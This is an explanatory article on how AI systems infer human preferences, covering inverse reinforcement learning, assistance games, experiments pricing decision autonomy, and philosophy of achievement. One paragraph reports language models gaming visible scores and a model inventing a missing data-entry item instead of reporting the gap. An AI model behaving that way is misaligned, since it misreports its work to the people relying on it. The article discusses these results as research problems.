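# Inferring human preferences for AI systems, including preferences about autonomy and achievement

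## How a machine can learn what someone wants from what they do

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that learn what people want, instead of having designers write the goal in by hand. These systems learn mostly from behaviour, including what people choose, correct, ask for or turn down. The field draws on computer science, economics and psychology, and its results go into assistants, which are programs and robots that act on someone's behalf. People often want to do part of a job themselves, and such assistants find this wish hard to accommodate.

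*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 401 people did a gratitude-writing exercise with AI help. About half had an autocomplete that offered the next few words whenever they paused for about a second. They could press Tab to accept the words or keep typing. The letter writers in this group accepted an average of 12% of the suggestions they either took or turned down. Even so, 40% of the autocomplete users who left comments named ideas as a benefit, and one participant wrote that the mostly unused suggestions had "spurred my thought process".

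A system that scores only the finished letter can interpret all those refusals only as a sign that the suggestions were not good enough, so it would offer better suggestions, then longer ones, and eventually the whole letter. That interpretation is partly right, since 27% of the autocomplete users complained of generic or off-target text. But people who accepted more of the suggestions also felt less strongly that the text was their own (a rank correlation of −0.43), even though they rated the experience as more pleasant, and their well-being rose no more than other people's. The correlation doesn't show that accepting suggestions weakened their sense of ownership, because people who cared less about the exercise to begin with may have accepted more suggestions. Still, a program that responded to every refusal by writing more could give this woman a better letter but take away the part of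 the writing she wanted to keep.

### Why designers do not just write the goal down

An engineer would describe the letter as a series of states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment, here the words on the page so far and the suggestion on display. An action is anything someone can do in that state, such as pressing Tab, typing a word or deleting a line. A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number according to how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, a program tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that lead to a high total reward, so what it learns to do depends on the reward function.

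Rules that people write by hand tend to leave something out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. Self-driving cars can have a milder version of this problem. The Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that people who are asked what they want from a self-driving car will say "collision avoidance". But cars that put safety above everything drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind one that had stalled for something like a blowing plastic bag.

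Language models still have this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models played text versions of small grid puzzles, each with a score the model could see and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In several puzzles the models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, and further reinforcement learning did not fix this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model doing office data entry finds an item missing and makes up an answer instead of reporting the gap.

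An engineer could patch each of these, but things that nobody knows how to measure are harder to deal with. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists human autonomy among them, along with happiness and good judgement, and warns that systems will optimise whatever is measurable, such as clicks and watch time. Someone writing a reward function for the letter could count spelling mistakes and minutes saved, but there is no obvious way to measure whether she said it herself.

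A machine does what it is programmed to do, but the program may fit its makers' intentions poorly. An early technical report by Nate Soares, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), therefore looks at ways to build a machine that learns what to value. In the more precise account given in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a person has a value function V, which assigns a value to each thing the person cares about. The system forms its own copy, V′, from the person's behaviour, which reveals V. The copy must also cover things the machine has never seen the person choose, which is difficult because human values shift with context and do not seem to reduce to a few simple principles.

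### Working backwards from choices

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the technique for behaviour that is already optimal. Later versions allow for mistakes, and the letter example shows how they work.

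The method starts with a list of candidate reward functions, in this case two. Under *Finish*, the writer just wants the letter done, so taking a suggestion is worth 1 to her and typing her own sentence is worth 0. Under *Own words*, these values are reversed. The system has no evidence yet about which is true, so it gives each a probability of one half.

Next comes a model of how she chooses, because people slip. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes the move that loses the game. A machine that took every move for a perfect one might well conclude that the player had wanted to lose. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

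P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here exp is the exponential function (exp(1) is about 2.72) and ∝ means "is proportional to". Work out exp(β × value) for every option, then divide each by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β, or beta, sets how reliably the person picks what she values more. With two options worth 1 and 0, it has this effect:

| β | Chance of picking the better option | Chance of picking the worse one |
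|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

When β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, her chance of choosing the better one approaches 100%. That chance depends only on β times the difference between the two values, so she makes big mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 1, she chooses an option that is better by 3 with the same 95% probability.

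*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from the fairly modest assumption that a person comes within some margin of the best choice on average and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that real errors are not random noise. People systematically misjudge high and low probabilities, for instance. No value of β captures such errors, but the formula is still the most common choice model in the field.

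In the last step, the system applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of what the person actually did under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and the writer ignores a suggestion and types her own sentence, that choice had a 73% chance under *Own words* and 27% under *Finish*, so the system moves from even odds to 73% for *Own words*. A second refusal raises this to 88%, and a third to 95%. If she turns down seven suggestions out of eight, close to the average among the letter writers, the odds reach about 400 to 1 in favor of *Own words*.

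Her one acceptance does little harm to the inference, because the model allows for lapses. With an infinite β, the acceptance would rule out *Own words* and the refusals would rule out *Finish*, leaving no candidates. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot inferred which places she valued, and then the robot took over. The robot did best when it assumed she was moderately reliable. When it assumed she chose at random, it learned nothing, and when it assumed she chose perfectly, it could not tell apart the many reward functions that make the same route the best one.

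The result depends heavily on which candidates the designer lists. A third candidate, *Bad suggestions*, could be that she wants only a good letter and the program's text would spoil it. Typing is again worth 1 and accepting 0, so refusals alone can never distinguish this candidate from *Own words*. If the designer leaves out *Own words*, Bayes' rule will put nearly all the probability on *Bad suggestions*, and the program will try to improve its prose even if she wants to write the letter herself.

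### Assistance games

Learning a person's reward function is not enough to make a robot helpful. A robot that watches someone every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and share the person's reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ (theta) represents what the person wants. The machine cannot observe θ, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

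A person in this game has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, unlike someone who is only being observed. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. An observer who took this choice at face value would conclude that she had no preference. What people do in front of a helper is partly meant to inform it, and turning down help can also be a way to inform it.

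Russell, a co-author of that paper and a computer scientist at Berkeley, has boiled the approach down to three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

- Realising human preferences as fully as possible is the machine's sole objective.
- At the outset the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the final source of evidence about them.

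Russell uses "behaviour" broadly in *If We Succeed*, to include inaction, requests, permissions and even the things people have made. He also defines preferences broadly, over complete futures. A complete future includes who wrote a letter as well as what it says, so his principles don't limit the machine to considering results.

The restriction to outcomes usually comes in later, when someone specifies the reward function. The general form R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) can depend on who did what, but in the office example a staple is worth the same whoever makes it, and in the grid simulation the reward depends only on features of the state. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language-model assistants. A language model guesses in plain words what the user intends and scores how well each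 guess fits the conversation. The assistant then asks a question only if the answer is likely to be worth the trouble of asking. In a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a system trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. The reward in this model is the value of the final state minus a penalty for the actions, so a user's own effort can only lower it. The household test also assumes that users hand over every physical action, so the assistant could never learn that a user would like to do a chore themselves.

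### What a rating of a chatbot's answer records

Chatbot training often uses the same mathematics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to one request and picks the better one. Jeon and colleagues treat this as the simplest case of their scheme, a choice between two options. In that case, the chance of picking answer A is exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]. Training fits a reward function to many of these choices, then adjusts the chatbot to earn more reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group this method with inverse reinforcement learning because both treat a person's choices as roughly maximising a reward that a system can recover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the connection.

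A rating reveals little about what the rater wants. She chooses between two answers the machine wrote and has no option to write one herself. If one answer gives a hint and the other the full solution, her choice might show a wish to do the work herself, but only if raters are shown such pairs. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training on an inferred reward often produces assistants that finish tasks on their own instead of helping people reach their own objectives.

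### The result, the decision and the work

A person who asks for help may care about the result, about who makes the decisions along the way, and about who does the work. The letter writer may want a letter that moves her mother, but she may also want to choose which memories go into it and to find the words herself. Delegation means handing a task, or the decisions within it, to someone or something else. She delegates the writing if she tells a program what to say and has it write the text, and she delegates the decisions if the program picks the memories and she writes about them.

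*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user, Maya, whose AI agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner recipe. She approves all four with a tap, so the agent does the work and she makes the final decision. She hesitates when it offers to turn her notes into a full entry in her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. She would probably miss the work of writing the journal entry, since the writing is much of the point. With the medication, she more likely wants to keep the decision, or simply fears a bad result. The paper itself divides delegation into execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Execution roughly corresponds to the work and authority to the decision, with the other two somewhere in between.

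Writers differ in which parts of the writing process they want to control when working with AI. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 writers. Those who write mainly for content, such as academics, wanted to keep control of the planning, while creative writers cared more about controlling the wording and revision.

Some experimental evidence suggests that who does the work and who makes the decisions can vary separately. Bui and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either autocomplete or a helper that only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. On a sliding scale between "me" and the AI, the people who got questions claimed more ownership of the text. The two groups did not differ detectably on the matching scales for control and leadership. They also did not differ detectably on a separate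 ownership questionnaire, so this evidence is tentative. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of 176 people doing professional writing, found that AI help can weaken the writer's sense that the text is hers, even when it reduces effort without much harm to the text. A score for the text alone would not measure that loss.

An autonomy preference is a wish to make a decision oneself, apart from any better result this brings. An achievement preference is a wish to bring about a result through one's own effort and skill. Anyone building an assistant needs to distinguish an autonomy preference from a wish to decide only for the sake of a better result. Maya may manage her own medication schedule only because she expects to make fewer mistakes than the agent, in which case a more accurate agent would change her mind. If she has an autonomy preference, she may want to go on deciding even when the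 agent is better at it.

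## Measuring how much people value making their own decisions

Maya may have various practical reasons for managing her own medication. She may expect to make fewer mistakes than the agent. She may think it would do about as well as she would on average but fear a rare disaster, or suspect that it serves the company that sells it. In each case she keeps the decision right (the authority to make a given choice) because of the results she expects from it, so her refusal to let the agent decide doesn't by itself show an autonomy preference.

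People who say in a survey that they value making their own choices are probably thinking of choices they would make better than anyone else. Freundt, Herz and Kopp argue in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) that neither surveys nor everyday behaviour can show whether people value choosing for its own sake or for its practical benefits, since nearly every real choice brings some practical benefit to the person who makes it. Economists have therefore designed artificial choices in which they can measure that benefit and subtract it, or remove it altogether.

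### A game that reveals the point of indifference

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) used the first method. Students in Zurich played in pairs, each with a principal and an agent. The principal started with the right to run a project, but the agent could take it over. Whoever ran the project picked one of two versions of it and an "effort" level from 0 to 100. Effort was only a number that set the percentage chance of success, and higher levels cost more. Nobody did any work, so we can learn about a preference for autonomy from the game, but not much about achievement.

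In the first of ten games, each player got 100 points if the project failed. If it succeeded, the player who preferred that version of the project got 220 points and the other got 190. An effort of E cost the player in charge 0.01 × E² points and cost the other player nothing.

The principal decided whether to delegate by naming a minimum effort, and the agent got the project only if the effort he had privately chosen was at least that high. Her best policy was to set the minimum at the level where she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over. With a higher minimum she might keep a project she would rather have given away, and with a lower one she might lose a project she wanted. This policy is best whatever she believes about the agent, so her guesses about him do not affect the measurement.

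A principal who cares only about her own average winnings should require a minimum effort of 40 from the agent before delegating. If she runs the project herself, her best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. If the agent runs it with effort e, she pays nothing and gets 100 + 0.9e on average, which reaches 136 when e is 40. If she requires 60 instead, she turns down an agent who would put in 50 and earn her 145. An agent who put in 60 would earn her 154, so she is giving up as much as 18 points to stay in charge.

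Risk aversion can't explain why the principal keeps the project. At an effort of 60, the project is equally likely to succeed under either player, and she earns more under the agent whether it succeeds (190 against 184) or fails (100 against 64). But she may be keeping it out of kindness, to spare the agent the cost of the effort, which would leave him with 184 or 64 instead of 190 or 100.

The second part of the experiment deals with motives like these. A principal's decisions in each game define two lotteries, or gambles with known odds and prizes. She faces the control lottery if she keeps the project, and the delegation lottery if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks his preferred version. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed her all 20 lotteries from the ten games in random order, without mentioning projects or agents or telling her that the lotteries came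 from her own decisions. Each lottery also paid another participant what the agent would have received.

For each lottery, the principal named the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of playing. A computer then drew a sum at random. If it was at least as large as her minimum, she received the drawn sum. Otherwise, she played the lottery. Her stated minimum affected only whether she received the drawn sum, not its size, so she had no reason to overstate or understate her minimum.

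During the game, her minimum had shown that she was indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it. This gives an equation:

price of control lottery + value of holding the right = price of delegation lottery

Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player affect both prices, just as they affected her decisions in the game. The pricing task leaves out only the decision right. If the right was worth nothing to her, the two prices should match. If she prices the delegation lottery higher, the difference is the compensation she needed to give up control, which economists call the control premium.

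On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than the control lotteries. The gap appeared in all ten games, and was positive on average for 83% of the principals and negative for 16%. Principals with a large gap in one game tended to have a large gap in the others, though this consistency was only moderate.

Bartling and colleagues also tested other explanations for the premium. The principals who were most averse to losses did not have larger premiums, which suggests that the premium doesn't come from a dislike of giving up a right they already held. Most principals (91%) would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves, which is evidence against an illusion of control, where people think their luck improves when they are personally involved. Confusion is harder to rule out in a game this complicated, although the principals raised and lowered their minimums roughly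 as the payoffs required.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) studied a choice closer to everyday delegation. Participants earned money if a quiz answer was right, and could bet on their own answer or on another participant's. According to Bartling and colleagues' summary, people relied on their own answers too much. Such bets are harder to interpret than lotteries, because people who overrate their own knowledge will also bet on themselves too often. Experimenters need to know what participants believed about each answer before attributing any of this to a preference for making their own decisions. Participants may also enjoy being right, which is closer to an achievement preference than to a wish to decide.

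### Pricing a choice that makes no difference

Freundt and colleagues used the second approach and removed the practical benefit of choosing. A person who is indifferent between two options is no better off picking one herself than letting someone else pick. If she will still pay to make the choice, she must have another reason.

Their online experiment had two steps. In the first, each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize, which a program adjusted after most choices to find the prize at which the person switched between lotteries. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2023), the working paper that preceded the published article, describes one participant who chose B whenever the larger prize was 2,200 or more and A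 whenever it was 2,180 or less. The program set his indifference point at 2,190.

In the second step, the participant was offered A and the version of B that she liked equally well. She could pay to choose between them herself or leave the choice to an anonymous participant who earned a fixed fee. The price varied over ten rounds and was sometimes negative, meaning she got a bonus for choosing. Someone who cares only about results would delegate at any positive price and choose for herself whenever there was a bonus.

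Among 1,422 participants, 19.1% behaved in that way, or close enough that their estimated price was zero. Another 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, and 27.1% were willing to pay, or give up a bonus, to have someone else choose. The average price was 67 points in favour of choosing, or 5.0% of the lottery's average payout. The working paper reports 5.2% for the same data because Freundt and colleagues compared the price there with expected utility, which accounts for each person's attitude to risk. The average combines opposing preferences, since those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's average payout to do so, and those who wanted to delegate would pay 9%.

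The method depends on people really being indifferent between A and B. The near-even split among the 743 participants who ended up choosing for themselves suggests they were, since 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. The average price was slightly higher, at 5.6%, among the half of the sample with the most consistent choices, for whom the program could locate the indifference point most exactly. Freundt and colleagues had to exclude 370 people whose indifference point the program could not find. In their online appendix (2026), they re-estimated the prices under three other assumptions about how people value money, and the average changed by less than one point.

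A premium of 5% looks much smaller than the 16.7% in Zurich. Freundt and colleagues think this is because their method isolates a single motive and leaves less room for error. The two percentages also measure different things. The Zurich figure compares the prices that people put on lotteries. When Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payouts instead, the gap was 7.1%, which is much closer to 5% but is not corrected for attitudes to risk or to the other player.

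### Whether it matters who would decide instead

Freundt and colleagues reran the online experiment with a coin toss in place of the anonymous participant. They also repeated the original version with students in a laboratory.

| Who decides if the participant does not | People | Average price | Pay to choose | Zero | Pay to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (online) | 1,422 | 67 points | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
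| Another person (students) | 123 | 43 points | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| A coin toss (online) | 195 | 33 points | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |

When a coin decided instead of another person, the average premium people put on making their own decisions fell by half. Among the 97 most consistent people in the coin version, it was only 15 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. So a good part of the premium in this task seems to be a dislike of having another person decide.

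Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They repeated the Zurich game in France and Japan. Some principals faced a human agent, and others faced a bot that always picked its preferred version of the project and set its effort at random. A third group faced the same bot acting for a passive human who received its winnings.

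Comparing these groups separates three motives. A principal who faces only a bot has no other person's decisions to escape and no one to exercise power over, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute her whole premium to self-reliance, the wish to carry out her own decision. Adding a passive human makes power a possible motive. Replacing the bot with a human decision-maker then adds independence, meaning freedom from other people's decisions.

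Self-reliance was the only motive with a clear positive effect, worth 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Independence and power added almost nothing in France, and their estimates were slightly negative in Japan. The three components add up to a premium of about 41 points against a human agent in France but only about 19 in Japan, so the Japanese principals were more reluctant to give up control to a bot than to a person. In Zurich, the premium was smallest in the games where the two players' interests conflicted most, which also counts against power as the main motive. If people had mainly wanted power over an opponent, the premium should have been largest in those games.

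The label "self-reliance" calls for caution because it covers whatever premium remains when the agent is a bot, including any error in the method. Ferreira and colleagues checked one alternative, a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found no sign of it. But each group had only 41 to 58 principals per country, too few to rule out a moderate effect of independence or power. Ferreira and colleagues also note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different game, found that independence mattered but power did not.

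Differences between the tasks may partly explain the disagreement. In the project game, the principal plans by choosing a version and an effort level, and keeping control means carrying out that plan. In the coin experiment, the participant only picks between two gambles she likes equally. People might care about carrying out their own plans no matter who or what would decide instead, but care about choosing between equally good options mainly when another person would otherwise choose for them. That would fit both results, but neither experiment tests it.

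Unlike the coin or the bot, an AI assistant studies the person and picks what it predicts she would want, which may feel more like help from a friend or more like interference. The two-step method could measure this directly, with an AI system replacing the anonymous participant. Since the person likes both options equally, doubts about the system's competence would give her no reason to refuse it. Her price could then be compared with the prices for a human and a coin. If it were close to the price for a coin, a designer would have less reason to worry about the assistant's small decisions.

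### What a few pence can show

The sums in these experiments are tiny. In the online study, ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average participant gave up less than seven pence to choose for themselves. People will pay that much on a whim or to have something to do.

Some evidence suggests that the premium grows with the stakes. When Bartling and colleagues doubled every payoff and cost, the premium roughly doubled too, rising by 18.6 points, or a little over one Swiss franc. The students in the table above also played for more money than the online participants, and their average price in points was not reliably different. Over this range, the premium looks more like a percentage of the stakes than a fixed amount. But the stakes ranged from pence to a few francs, which is too small to conclude that Maya would give up 5% of her salary for the right to negotiate it herself.

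The premium could become negative when more is at stake. Bartling and colleagues mention an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) in which some people let someone else choose between a fair and an unfair split of money, though they gained nothing by doing so. Someone facing a grave medical decision might similarly prefer not to make it.

Experiments with small stakes can show that people value making their own decisions. More than half the participants would pay to choose between two equally good gambles themselves, even though the choice takes no skill and reveals nothing about who they are. A reward function that counts only results would misrepresent these people's preferences. Psychologists have long expected something like this, since self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic human need. But lotteries can't measure how much people would pay to make choices they care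 about, such as which memories go into a letter.

We cannot estimate how much a person values making hundreds of choices herself by multiplying the price she puts on one of them by the number an assistant might take over. Freundt and colleagues point out that autonomy may be like other goods, with each extra unit worth less than the last. A person who makes all her own decisions might gladly give up the least interesting ones, then value the rest more as they become fewer.

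### People who pay not to choose

An assistant needs a default for decisions that it could either make or leave to its user. By a rough calculation from the online results, letting everybody choose in the lottery task is worth an average of 67 points more per person than delegating for everybody. That average includes a loss of 119 points for each of the 27.1% who would rather not choose. If the system knew who they were and delegated only for them, the average gain would rise to about 99 points. Letting everybody choose is therefore the better of the two uniform rules for this task, but it misses about a third of the available benefit.

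It is hard to predict who wants to delegate. In the working paper, men would pay about 34 points more than women to choose for themselves, but gender, age, income, education, marriage, children and language together explained only about 1% of the variation between people. Standard questionnaires on autonomy and the desire for control did not reliably predict how much people would pay either. Nationality may be a better predictor. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that the preference was widespread across nine countries but that its strength differed starkly between them. But a national average is a poor guide to one user, and an assistant would do better to start with a default that is easy to change and learn from what each person does with it.

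An AI assistant should not infer too much from a single act of delegation. Some people may delegate because they like to randomise between nearly equal options, a preference that earlier experiments have also found. This preference would make their first-step choices slightly inconsistent, and people with slightly inconsistent choices were indeed more often willing to pay to delegate (34%, against 22% of the most consistent people). Someone like this has no general aversion to deciding. She may be happy to let an assistant pick between two similar flights and still want to decide whether to travel at all.

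Asking her each time also has a drawback. Freundt and colleagues measured what people prefer once they have an offer to delegate, and they concede that some people might be better off if someone else chose without ever making the offer. An assistant that asks before every small decision could not find out whether she is one of them.

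## What effort and accomplishment contribute to well-being

The lottery experiments measure how much people value making a decision, but not how much they value accomplishing something, because picking a lottery takes no work. Suppose the letter writer could get the same letter, word for word, either by spending an evening writing it or by having a program produce it from her notes in seconds. Her mother would be equally moved either way. Would the writer herself be better off if she did the work?

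Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for how well a life goes for the person living it. A person with an achievement preference would rather do the work herself, but that doesn't show that doing it is good for her. People want some things that do them no good, and they can benefit from things they don't want at the time. If effort itself adds to well-being, an assistant could leave people worse off by taking over work they were glad to lose.

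### What the main theories say

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, this means that a person's welfare depends solely on how her life feels from the inside. To a hedonist, the evening of writing is good for the letter writer if her absorption and pride outweigh her frustration. Whether she really wrote the letter makes no difference in itself. If a program steered her, word by word, to a letter it had already composed, and she never found out, she would benefit just as much.

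According to desire theories, a person's life goes better when her desires come true, whether or not she knows it. The hidden steering therefore deprives the writer of something if she wants to have written the letter herself, but not if she only wants her mother to have a good letter. On this view, effort matters exactly as much as she wants it to, which suits value learning because it also starts from what people want. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, defends a narrower view, on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. A woman who has always written her own letters would then have more at stake than one who wanted to try it once.

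Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship, pleasure and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In *Failure*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford objects that putting achievement on the list doesn't explain why it is valuable. She also finds desire theories unsatisfactory, because getting something you want isn't necessarily more valuable when it is difficult to get. She also thinks an achievement can be valuable for someone who never desired it, though she admits this is controversial.

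The usual test case is Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine, which can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, unaware of the tank and feeling that you were writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to plug in for life. If nothing mattered except how life feels, they would have no reason to refuse, so they seem to care about actually doing things. Bradford counts achievement among the main reasons people prefer life outside the machine.

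The main reply to the experience machine argument is that people may refuse the machine just because they are attached to the life they already have. In a reversed version of the case, people imagine learning that they have been in the machine all along and can either stay or leave for an unfamiliar real life. Anyone who cared above all about reality should leave, yet many people say they would stay. Hedonists can add that refusing the machine shows only what people want, which may be a poor guide to what is good for them. These replies make the argument against hedonism weaker than it first appears. They matter less to someone designing an assistant, who has reason to respect a person's wish to have really written a novel even if philosophers never settle whether fulfilling that wish is good for the person.

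### When something difficult counts as an achievement

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the fullest account of achievement. An achievement consists of a process that is difficult for the person and a product that the process competently brings about. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but riding a helicopter to the top is not.

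The competence condition, which roughly requires that a person know what she is doing, rules out flukes. In one of Bradford's examples, a man who has never played golf swings facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. As von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, the person needs enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause the product, and beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more. A person who asks a chatbot for a letter and sends the result has a weak claim to an achievement, because asking is easy and she knows little about how her request produced those words. Her claim is stronger if she struggles through thirty drafts with it.

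Bradford treats difficulty as a matter of effort but, as von Kriegstein explains her view, counts only effort above a certain intensity. If all effort counted, ten hours of television at an effort of 1 an hour would total 10, making it more difficult than one hour of hard climbing at an effort of 8. A threshold of 5 avoids this result by excluding the effort of watching television.

On this account an achievement needn't have a valuable product. Climbing a mountain can be an achievement even though being at the top is worth little in itself. Bradford explains the value of achievements through perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. An achievement exercises the will because it is difficult and reason because it takes competence, and she thinks combining the two in one process adds further value.

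*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) retells a thought experiment meant to show that people value difficulty for its own sake. In a utopia where everything anyone could need is available at the touch of a button, and a pill cures boredom, people would still make their lives challenging. Since the challenges would serve no further purpose, the argument goes, people must value the difficult process itself. A hedonist could answer that people would seek challenges because they are fun, and the pill only removes boredom. Even if achievement is valuable, its value may not be a part of well-being. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value* (2016) points out that people can sacrifice their well-being for an achievement. For example, a novelist who ruins her health for a great book may have done something worthwhile that was bad for her.

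### Goals, effort and sacrifice

Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, argues that achieving a goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is crazy or immoral. Having a goal takes more than a desire, because the person must intend to bring something about through her own efforts. To achieve the goal, those efforts must help produce the result. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, imagines starting a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, and then a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions. He has the riches he wanted, but he didn't achieve his goal, because his efforts didn't produce them. Similarly, an AI assistant that finishes somebody's project may give them the result they wanted without the achievement.

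Many goals are also goals to do one thing *rather than* another, which Bradford calls contrastive ends. Suppose Henry is running his first marathon and aims to run the whole course rather than stop to walk. If he walks the last mile, he fails even though he finishes. If a tornado cancels the race, he neither succeeds nor fails. The letter writer may want to write the letter herself rather than have it written for her. If so, a program that gives her a finished letter makes her fail at what she was trying to do.

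Keller also thinks that achieving a goal adds more to welfare the more productive effort goes into it. Portmore objects that this rewards pointless work. Suppose he could do some very simple sums with a calculator or with pencil and paper, and the choice made no difference to his enjoyment or to anything else that affects his welfare. By Keller's rule, he should use pencil and paper because it is more tedious. The rule also implies that he should read Hemingway's complete works instead of Tolstoy's if the two were equally long and good but Hemingway's came in more volumes and so took more trips to the library.

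Portmore thinks sacrifice is what counts, by which he means knowingly choosing something worse for oneself for the sake of an end. Achieving a goal is worth more to someone who has sacrificed for it because the sacrifice was then not in vain. This view would change our account of when an AI's help does harm. If effort itself adds value, an assistant that spares a novelist work deprives her of something from the first page. If Portmore is right, she loses nothing by avoiding sacrifices she hasn't made yet, but it matters a great deal that the years she has already given up come to something. He also allows that events other than achievements can redeem a sacrifice, so a program that finished the novel for her might redeem those years, if a finished novel is what would make them worthwhile in her own eyes.

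### Needless difficulty, drudgery and talent

Dunkle gives another example of needless difficulty. A writer injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, under her skin before she starts an essay. The essay becomes harder to write, so if difficulty adds value, the injection seems to have improved her achievement. Dunkle responds by measuring difficulty by the effort the average person doing similar things would need. Her pain doesn't make essays harder for other people, so on this measure it need not count toward the difficulty.

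*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) distinguishes difficulty that belongs to a task from difficulty that gets in its way. Hirji's example, adapted from Virginia Woolf, is a brother and sister in Elizabethan England with equal talent for poetry. William spends his days writing and revising. Judith is busy with housework and struggles to find time to write and to convince herself that writing isn't a trivial distraction. They may exert the same effort, but much of Judith's goes into getting to write at all, and she never writes the poems she could have written.

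This is probably the most useful idea in the debate for anyone building an assistant. A machine that did Judith's housework would have made her life easier and let her spend more effort on the difficulties of poetry. But which difficulties belong to a task depends on the person. Spelling is an obstacle for most letter writers, but someone learning the language may be writing the letter specifically to practice spelling.

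Drudgery is a harder case for Bradford. Washing all your clothes with a washboard would be very difficult, so by her definition it is an achievement, yet nobody seems to have a reason to do it. She replies that people do choose such work in their free time, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily buy better. Leisure is good evidence of what people value for its own sake, and many popular hobbies are hard. Most people shouldn't wash by hand, she says, because they have more valuable things to do, including other achievements such as raising a family.

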